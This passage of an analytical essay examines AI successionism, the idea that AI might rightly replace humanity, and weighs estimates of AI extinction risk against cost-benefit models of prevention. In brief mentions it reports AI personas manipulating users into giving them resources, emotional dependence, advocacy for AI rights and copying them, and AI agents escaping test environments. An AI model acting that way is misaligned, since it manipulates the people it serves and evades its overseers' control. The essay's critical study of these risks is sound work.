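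Sutton also has a reason that does not depend on evolution. He told Patel he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries had in mind. Sutton also worries that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control, and he considers cooperation the source of everything good. His worry about concentrated power is reasonable. But people can cooperate with AIs only if there are still people, so his argument supports sharing the world with AIs much better than leaving it to them.

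### Whether anyone could stop it

Sutton gave Patel four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

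Patel agreed with all four claims. Sutton thinks they are sure to come true, but small doubts about each one add up. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about two in three.

Countries have sometimes restrained themselves without a world government, which weakens the first reason. They phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and as far as anyone knows, no scientist has cloned a human baby, although researchers cloned a sheep in 1996. AI is much more profitable than either, so it would be harder to give up. The fourth reason is also incomplete, because beings that gain power need not take all of it or kill those who have less. Sutton himself concludes that the successors will be either AIs or AI-augmented people, so even if he is right on every point, people might be succeeded only by their own enhanced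 descendants.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, make the related claim about automation that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it (quoted in Kulveit 2025, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*). This may be true for a single company, whose restraint would mostly benefit its rivals. But that is a reason for companies and countries to seek an agreement, and a reason to hurry only if no agreement is possible.

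Even if succession is inevitable, it could still be terrible. Death is inevitable too, but nobody concludes that it is good or that doctors should stop working. Sutton avoids this mistake. He says succession could turn out well or badly, though he encourages people to think positively about it.

Even if AI succession were inevitable, resisting it would be a waste of effort only if resistance changed nothing, including the date. If AIs were certain to kill everyone eventually, delaying them by a century would still allow nearly everyone alive today to live out their lives. People might also be able to influence whether the AIs are conscious, whether anyone dies early, and whether those who object can carry on living as they do now. Patel accepts that succession is coming but still wants to steer it for these reasons.

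Sutton wants any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement, quoted in Jacobin, that "we should not resist succession". Change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and succession would not be inevitable if enough people could refuse it.

He also argues that AI would take away less control than people imagine, because most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and even citizens of democracies often have little control over their governments. But the leaders who control nuclear weapons need food and breathable air like everyone else, so they would probably suffer in a nuclear war, while AIs might not.

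Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that anyone who claims to understand the "arc of history" deserves immediate suspicion, because every genocidal ideology has made such a claim. This is a good reason to check the steps in Sutton's argument carefully, but it can't show that any of them is false, since demographers also predict where history is going and are often right.

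### AIs as our descendants

Parents usually hope their children will outlive them and do better than they did. Moravec called future machines our "mind children" because he thought we should feel the same way about them. In a passage Kulveit quotes, he describes them as "ourselves in more potent form" and says this is why they alarm him less than they alarm others.

Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. But if we are equally free to take either attitude, calling AIs our children doesn't justify giving them control of the world. The justification would have to come from what the AIs are like. Patel said kinship isn't enough in any case, because the Nazis were human, and people would be very worried about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. He thinks parents should teach a child to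 be honest and to refuse to do harm, without planning the child's whole career. When Sutton asked whether there are values everyone can agree on, Patel said he didn't think so, but that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

The philosopher John Danaher gives a careful version of the argument from kinship in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He begins with Scheffler's claim that our lives would lose much of their meaning if nobody came after us, and infers that we have reason to make successors more likely. He then argues that robots could fill this role better than human children if they shared our ways of thinking, values and projects, but not our diseases and frailty. He concludes that we have a reason to create such robots, because having them as heirs would make what we do now more meaningful. He does not say that this reason outweighs every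 other obligation.

Scheffler was writing about human beings, but Danaher's argument requires only "human-like" beings. Danaher defends the change with Scheffler's case of worldwide infertility, in which people would despair even though most of the missing generations would have been other people's descendants. He concludes that genetic ties do not matter. The case does suggest that future people need not be our relatives, but the despair may still be about the loss of human beings.

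Danaher also argues that we can judge whether anybody is conscious only by their behavior, so artificial offspring that behaved like us should worry us no more than our own children do. But we also know that our children have the same kind of brain as we do, whereas a machine may only have learned from human writing to talk as if it had feelings.

A larger problem with using the argument to defend replacement is that Danaher allows people to have both biological and artificial offspring, and his own reasoning favours having both. If human beings have an 80% chance of surviving the next thousand years, artificial offspring have a 90% chance, and the two chances are independent, then the chance that someone will be there to carry on our projects is 90% with artificial offspring alone and 98% with both. Replacing people would make sense on these grounds only if keeping both were impossible,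 or if people were a serious danger to their artificial offspring.

The family comparison also leaves out how children inherit. They grow up over decades among older people who can correct them, and their parents don't have to die early to make room. It is also odd to call people outside a company the parents of an AI it built. Most people already want human children to inherit the future, and Kulveit objects that succession would deny them that inheritance.

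Another reply appeals to loyalty. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, but he bets that even Page would side with humanity. He also argues that it would not be racist for a Native American to want English colonists not to wipe out Native Americans. He thinks the basic rights to life, liberty and property explain why, and that aliens who wanted to kill us would not be as superior as they believed.

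This is a convincing objection to violent replacement, whoever the successors are, but it doesn't apply if nobody uses force and people simply stop having children. To oppose that, critics need something closer to the arguments of Cohen and Williams that people may value humanity because it exists and is theirs. Such an attachment can be reasonable even if it isn't binding on people who don't share it.

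### What would make a successor worthy

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, accepts that many possible AIs would make bad successors to humanity, and wants people to aim for a "worthy successor". In his metaphor, reported in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), consciousness is a flame and humanity is a torch that carries it. He suggests that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and produce kinds of experience and value that we cannot imagine. The title of his interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, describes the successor as a civilisation that uses AI rather than an AI itself.

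Alexander describes a wide range of possible outcomes. At one extreme, robots with recognisable hopes, art and political squabbles settle the galaxy and remember their human ancestors fondly. At the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects the default outcome to be somewhere in between. The table lists what he would want in a successor and how far anyone could check for each quality.

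| Trait | Why Alexander wants it | Could anyone check? |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Losing it forever might be a total loss | No accepted test exists |
| Distinct individuals | A society would be a better heir than a hive mind | Partly, by seeing whether copies develop different memories and aims |
| Art, science, philosophy and curiosity | An AI built for one goal might value none of them for their own sake | People can judge the results, but the motive is harder to see |
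| No use of force | People have rights to life, liberty and property | Only from how the AI behaves while people can still stop it |

The lack of a good test matters a great deal if worthy successors are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten out of 100 AIs would be worthy, and that a test passes all ten but also passes one in ten of the others. Nineteen AIs would pass, nine of them unworthy. A judge who handed over the world to an AI that had passed would be wrong nearly half the time and could not reverse the decision.

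It's also unclear who should judge. The developer would have a financial interest in a favourable verdict, and the AI might have learned to say what its judges wanted to hear. Kulveit notes that some personas of OpenAI's GPT-4o persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, though these personas weren't necessarily any wiser about morality. The people who would be replaced have the strongest claim to decide, but few of them could evaluate the evidence. Alexander concludes that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate, and that neither will appear by default.

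Opponents of succession can accept some changes. Kulveit allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to something else. He accuses successionists of defending this modest claim when challenged, then acting as if it justified whatever successors competition produces.

Gradual change that every generation endorses seems different from replacement, because people can see the results so far and stop. If a generation lasts 25 years, a thousand-year transition would give them 40 chances to change their minds. But each generation might approve of a small step and still end up somewhere the first would have hated, as a medieval bishop would probably hate modern Europe. Most of us think the bishop would be wrong, because people had good reasons for many of the changes. If later generations agreed only because AIs had shaped what they wanted, their agreement would count for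 much less.

### Transforming people instead of replacing them

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the word "successionism" draws attention to one route to the end of the human species and obscures another. AI successionists want independent AIs to displace us. Torres compares these AIs to an invasive species on an island. Many other people in Silicon Valley want to become posthuman themselves, by enhancing their bodies, merging with machines or running their minds on computers. They may strongly oppose AI successionism because they want to be among the successors.

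Torres divides the project into two steps: creating or becoming a new posthuman species, and then having that species take humanity's place. On the replacement view, both should happen, while on the coexistence view, posthumans should appear but ordinary people should be able to continue alongside them. Torres finds coexistence totally implausible because ordinary people would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted.

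That does not necessarily follow, because posthumans, like AIs, could support ordinary people with a tiny share of their resources. Posthumans who had once been human might also have relatives and friends who chose not to change. But, as with AIs, nobody could guarantee that the support would last.

Torres's examples show that powerful people are interested in becoming posthuman, but are weak evidence that those people want humanity to die out. Altman has said people must merge with machines to survive, and he signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains so they can be digitised. Amodei has written that digital minds might someday help humanity overcome its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should disappear. Torres even counts Alexander as a pro-extinctionist, although Alexander argues against replacement by force and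 thinks the kind of AI he would accept won't appear by default.

Still, the distinction is useful, because only becoming posthuman could lead to what Erler calls a benign extinction, in which the species ends but its members live on. Alexander doubts that merging would last. People have not merged with tools such as swords or cars, even where surgery could make it possible. In chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone for about ten years after Deep Blue's victory, but the human player no longer adds anything. If other work follows the same course, people who merged with AI to keep up would soon fall behind it anyway.

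A post by Musk shows how hard it can be to tell what someone is endorsing. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over control. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers thought Musk was saying AI should replace us. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and said Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that people are building a successor species.

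The post does not say that people should disappear, and superintelligence could spread to other stars while people stayed on Earth. Musk also took humanity's side in his argument with Page. But in 2014 he used the same image as a warning, saying he hoped we were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence, and he now describes that role as a success. This change gives the critics' reading some support, but it doesn't show whether he would call it a success if no people were left.

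### How common these views are

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox, the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US AI policy. When former congressman Brad Carson said that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be okay if humans did not survive, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

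Vox concludes that the view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. The symposium shows that the view has supporters inside important companies, but not how many, because Faggella invited the audience. Some attendees hoped to enhance people and did not call themselves successionists. Faggella's remark to Carson also suggests that he considers his own view rare.

Vox's evidence of wealthy support is mixed as well. The investor Marc Andreessen has named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he could like their hostility to regulation without accepting their views about humanity. Kulveit quotes a passage from Andreessen's manifesto in which he says that people will always be the masters of technology. Landymore's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that the author David A. Price calls technologists who would accept being surpassed or eliminated by AI "cheerful apocalyptics".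 Nobody has properly counted how many technologists hold this attitude.

The most often cited figures on how many AI professionals accept human extinction by AI come from Andrew Critch, the AI researcher who coined the term "successionism". In 2023 he recalled that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction had argued that extinction by AI would be morally okay, and that about another 5% had argued it would be good. In 2024 he said that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, seemed to feel okay with causing human extinction to achieve other goals.

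These estimates rest on his memory of conversations with hundreds of colleagues. He did not choose them at random, and people with unusual opinions about extinction may be more likely to discuss it with him and easier to remember. The error could therefore be larger than the margin of about three percentage points that a figure of 10% would have in a random sample of 300 people. "Okay" could also mean anything from welcoming a takeover next year to accepting a peaceful handover in the distant future.

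Critch's figures should also be compared with those for the public. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 6% to 9% of respondents said that human extinction would be good. That question didn't mention AI, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that AI professionals may be no more tolerant of extinction than the public. The professionals' opinions matter more because some of them decide how to build and release AI.

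### Why the ideas might spread

Kulveit thinks successionism spreads mainly because it relieves a conflict for people in AI. Most of them know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic and are building it anyway, but they want to think of themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad, and extinction is frightening. People don't want to be on the losing side of history, and after centuries of progress, they expect technology to make life better. Successionism removes all these tensions by casting AI developers as heroes who are bringing about a good and inevitable future.

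New ideologies usually combine old ideas, and Kulveit lists several that could support letting AI replace people. Contempt for human cruelty makes the end of humanity seem less tragic. The history of civil rights makes loyalty to humanity look like another form of bigotry. AIs may spread such ideas too, since a persona that convinces users it is conscious may get them to protect and copy it. Companies counteract this by training their models to seem harmless and, often, to deny being conscious.

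Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but he doesn't mean his account of why it spreads to prove that, and a comforting belief can be true. One could give a similar explanation for fear of AI, since people who fear it may enjoy feeling that they have understood something very important that others have missed. To explain why most people in AI are not successionists, Kulveit suggests that more popular beliefs relieve the same discomfort, such as the belief that it is better for the good guys to build AGI first.

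He offers no data, but if he is right, the tension should be greatest among people who work closest to advanced AI and should grow as AGI approaches. Successionism should then be more common among those people and become increasingly common. A survey could test this if it followed the same people over time. Otherwise, a high share of successionists at AI companies might only mean that people who already liked the idea had gone to work there.

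## How likely extinction is and how much prevention is worth

Step 5 of the argument is that the risk of extinction is large enough, and can be reduced enough, to be a policy priority. This depends on the chance that AI will cause human extinction and on how much governments could lower that chance, neither of which anyone can measure.

### What people have estimated

The best-known figure comes from an October 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

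A year earlier, Ezra Karger and colleagues had held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* puts the specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Months of structured debate hardly brought the two groups closer.

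The institute then chose 22 people who disagreed strongly and had them work through the question together. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in March 2026 put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points of that due to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its expert panel's views in May and June 2026 on a lesser disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years.

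| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned group of the 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group of the 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
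| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

Only the 2022 tournament produced figures for extinction alone. The researchers' 5% includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered, and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. Most of these figures are therefore higher than the estimates the same people would give for extinction alone.

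### The September 2026 statements

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. In his announcement, quoted in Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, he said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff who sound moderate in the press express fear in private.

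Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about this belief. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%. He considered the risk from existing models low, but worried that later systems could improve themselves, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one. Maxwell adds that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's post contains no such condition, and he seems to have meant the risk on the current course.

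Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, also said that week that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Hubinger's figure is much higher than the panel's. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median expert gave a 5% chance that a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave twice that chance of a disaster killing everyone, and over a period less than half as long. He knows more than most of the panel about what Anthropic's systems can do and how well its safety methods work. But people who worry about AI are more likely to choose a career in alignment, so we can't assume his opinion is typical of people with inside knowledge.

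Such warnings are hard to dismiss as advertising when they come from Coxon, who had just left, or from a manager who says his own department lacks a plan. They are good evidence that some well-placed people are sincerely afraid, but they don't establish how likely extinction is.

### Why these numbers are weak evidence

Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can check extinction forecasts this way, so the next best test is whether the forecasters predict other things well. By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, and specialists 8.6%.

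This may not be a good reason to trust the specialists about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions. The most accurate participants were also no more or less worried about the long term than the others.

The answers also depend heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but researchers with firm estimates would not have produced this pattern.

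The choice of respondents can matter even more. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put a similar question to the audience, the average answer was about 50%, but people who attend such events are not typical. Surveys of AI researchers have a milder form of the same problem because most of those invited don't reply, though Grace has defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little familiarity with the basic ideas of AI safety, and that this explained part of their disagreement.

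Public figures use "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, in different senses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. It lists estimates from about 10–25% (Amodei, for a catastrophic outcome) to 99.99% (Yampolskiy). Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

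Sebastian Benthall, who studies systems of many interacting agents, raises a different objection in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026). He uses a standard formula for risk, which multiplies a hazard's probability by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. If the fear is that AI will help someone design a virus, the hazard is the virus, and virologists know more than AI researchers about whether one could kill everybody. He adds that if such a virus is possible, someone may eventually design it without AI, so governments should invest in public health in any case.

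Benthall is right that AI researchers' authority doesn't extend to virology. His point about timing is weaker. If a virus that could kill everyone arrives 20 years sooner because of AI, it may come before the vaccines and detection systems that could have stopped it.

### Why zero is not a safe substitute

A government that dismisses the estimates as guesses and acts as if the risk were zero is also relying on an estimate, and an extreme one. Justifying it would require a strong argument that AI can't cause extinction. RAND's researchers looked for such an argument about particular threats and couldn't rule extinction out.

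Uncertainty about whom to believe also does not bring the average close to zero. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the sceptics' 0.12% is the right figure and a 10% chance that the concerned group's 20% is. Their overall estimate should be

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

Their 2.1% estimate is 17 times the sceptics' figure, even though they think the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right as the concerned group. To get below 0.5%, they would have to give the concerned group's view less than a 2% chance of being right. The calculation shows how confident in the sceptics one must be to treat the risk as negligible, but it does not make 2.1% a reliable number.

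In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers takes the question seriously without having an answer. Jacob Tsimerman, who co-wrote the taxonomy of extinction scenarios, won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately left mathematical research for AI safety. He then invited Gowers to advise his new institute, and Gowers writes that he accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had always been more anxious about climate change. In early 2025, his main argument against the danger was that an AI could not want to kill us unless it had wants. He now regards this as a first reaction that others had answered long ago.

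Gowers gives no probability of his own and says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular view. But he notes that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

### What a small reduction would be worth

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, for instance when they decide whether to require safer car seats. The value of a statistical life is the sum a government is willing to spend to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate it from what people will pay for safety, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

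That is the value the US Department of Transportation uses for 2024. The Census Bureau estimates that the country had about 342 million people in mid-2025. If a policy lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, its value to Americans alive today would be

342 million × 0.001 × $13.7 million ≈ $4.7 trillion

The calculation comes to $13,700 per American, about a sixth of annual GDP per person. It ignores foreigners and everyone not yet born. With rounder inputs of 340 million people and $13 million, the total is $4.4 trillion.

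Most of the uncertainty is about the 0.001, which is the risk without the policy multiplied by the share of that risk the policy removes. The lowest risk in the table is the upper limit that Growiec and Prettner attribute to LeCun. The others are the superforecasters' figure, the specialists' figure and a round 10%.

| Chance of extinction without the policy | Policy removes 1% of it | Policy removes 10% of it |
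|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $5 billion | $47 billion |
| 0.38% | $180 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| 3% | $1.4 trillion | $14 trillion |
| 10% | $4.7 trillion | $47 trillion |

The largest value is 10,000 times the smallest, so a government can't use this method to decide how much to spend without narrower inputs. But some conclusions hold across most of the table. A programme costing a few billion dollars would be worthwhile even at LeCun's ceiling if it removed 1% of the risk. A programme costing a trillion would be worthwhile only if the risk were substantial and the programme had a real effect on it.

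The method is also unreliable for the largest figures, because people who would pay $137 to avoid a tiny risk can't pay a thousand times as much to avoid a risk a thousand times as large. Forty-seven trillion dollars is $137,000 for every American, including children, and most families don't have that much. That cell is better read as "a large share of what the country can afford".

### The case that does not need distant generations

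Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives a fuller version of this calculation, covering disasters from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war that kill at least five billion people. Ord estimated the chances over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined chance is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. Since such a disaster would kill at least five people in nine, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

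They then list measures that the US government could take, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and funding research on alignment. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the chance of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. To be cautious, they use the lowest official value of a life at the time, $7 million, and assume that the government pays immediately but the benefits arrive only after ten years, discounted at 7% a year. The benefit is still $646 billion. About 80% of that, $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, which is more than the cost. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

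Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis because they think the argument from future generations would demand too much. If the loss of trillions of possible lives outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people would pay only about as much as their own safety is worth to them, and there would still be far more prevention than there is now. Shulman and Thornley expect this approach to reduce existential risk by almost as much as the more demanding policy, though it would leave out projects such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation, which do little for people alive today.

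Their result is less informative about AI than it looks, because work on AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they itemise, and most of the rest is for pandemics. The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, which they defend by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one.

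But on their most cautious assumptions, and counting only Americans alive today, the $10 billion for AI safety pays for itself if it has just a one in 50,000 chance of preventing a disaster this decade.

### How much of national income to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) compares AI with Covid-19. In 2020 Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to avoid a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of them. If AI is at least as dangerous, similar spending might make sense.

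His model has a single moment of danger, ten years away. The chance of extinction at that moment is

δ = δ0 × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^k]

where δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and k is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The last parameter, ξ, is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's central values are 1% for δ0 and one half for both φ and ξ. He values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, and gives future generations no weight.

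With these values, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure is 8.3% of GDP if the risk starts at 0.5%, and 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as their own. Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also ran ten million simulations with random values, including starting risks between zero and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

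These percentages look far too high for the risks Jones assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about 1.6 years' income, or $134,000. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one year. If it counted the cost of all ten years and kept Jones's other assumptions, it would justify no spending at a starting risk of 1%. Spending would become worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. At 5%, the researchers' median, the best amount would be 8.3% of GDP, and it would reach 15.8% only at a risk of 10%.

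This correction doesn't make prevention a bad investment, because Jones assumes that safety is extremely expensive. In his model, spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At that rate, $400 billion would lower it by about 0.005 points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from the same sum. Whose estimate is closer probably depends on how much has already been done. The first few billion dollars can pay for obvious measures, such as testing models before release, and later spending is likely to achieve less. So a government could have good reason to spend many times what it spends now, but not several per cent of GDP.

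### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that people who think extinction is very likely should put less value on preventing it now. Suppose that every century has the same risk of extinction, r, and that each century humanity lives through is worth v. If people survive this century, the expected value of what follows is

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

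Lowering this century's risk by an amount d is therefore worth d × v/r. If r is 0.1%, humanity can expect about 1,000 more centuries, and a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth one of them. If r is 20%, humanity can expect five more, and the same reduction is worth 0.5% of a century. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than v, the value of one century, because the risk returns in the next century.

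The usual reply, made by Ord and others, is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will then fall sharply. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is again worth about 1,000 centuries in expectation. Thorstad doubts that there are good grounds for expecting such a fall. AI could provide such grounds, since an aligned superintelligence might help prevent wars and pandemics, but each more capable system might also bring a new danger.

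Thorstad's argument is a serious problem for any case that rests on an enormous future. It hardly affects the calculation based on present lives, because most people alive today will die within a century anyway. A continuing risk of 20% per century would shorten an average person's remaining life by less than a tenth, so preventing their death now would be worth nearly as much as it would be without that risk.

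### Whether anyone should multiply these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid from its orbit. AI risk has no past cases or theory to base an estimate on, which leaves only personal judgement. On this view, multiplying that judgement by $13.7 million makes it look more precise than it is.

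A government can avoid this problem by asking how small a reduction in the risk of extinction would still justify a given measure. With the same figures for population and the value of a life, $10 billion is worth spending if it reduces the chance of extinction by about one in 470,000. The government can judge whether a particular measure is likely to do better than that without knowing the exact probability of extinction.

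But many other dangers would also clear such a low bar. People can imagine hundreds of ways for the world to end, and a government that spent $10 billion on each would soon run out of money. It would have to require some evidence for each danger, and the evidence for AI is stronger than for most. Systems are improving quickly, developers admit that they can't yet align superintelligence, and AI agents have already broken out of test environments.

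A bigger difficulty is that a policy might raise the risk of extinction. Suppose a law has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then only 0.01 points, which is worth about $470 billion instead of $4.7 trillion. If the two chances are equal, the law's expected value is zero, however high the risk of extinction is. This objection applies least to research and testing, which are unlikely to increase the danger much, and most to attempts to halt AI development, which might drive it into secret or military programmes.

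### Whether people alive today should accept a high risk

Counting only present lives can also lead to the opposite conclusion. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today might gain from developing superintelligence even if the risk is very high, because without it they will all die anyway. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

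His simplest model allows two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never to build it. Let L0 be the number of years an average person has left without it, L1 the number if it succeeds, and p the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Launching gives an expected (1 − p) × L1 years, so it increases life expectancy if

(1 − p) × L1 > L0

which is the same as

p < 1 − L0/L1

Bostrom sets remaining life expectancy without superintelligence (L0) at 40 years. He supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy with superintelligence (L1) would then be around 1,400 years, and launching it would increase life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97%.

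The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years and on there being no third choice. His own formulas give much lower limits under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Launch now if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| Success gives people 1,400 years | 97% |
| Success gives people 60 years | 33% |
| 1,400 years, but people discount the future by 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, and waiting lowers the risk by a tenth each year | 19% |
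| 1,400 years, and waiting halves the risk each year | 3% |

In the last two rows, people can wait without giving up superintelligence. About 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting, before they can benefit, but each year also makes the launch safer for everyone else. The comparison with "never" is therefore little help in deciding whether to launch today. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, found something similar in an earlier model of Jones's, where the case for accepting high risks weakened once people could pause to work on safety or get richer without advanced AI.

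In Bostrom's more complex versions, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. He usually finds that the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The model leaves out most of what people care about besides their own lifespan. A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that ordinary people also have preferences about the world they leave behind. This can be added to the condition. If someone values the survival of their children and of humanity as much as X extra years of their own life, and humanity would otherwise survive, the condition becomes

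p < 1 − (L0 + X)/(L1 + X)

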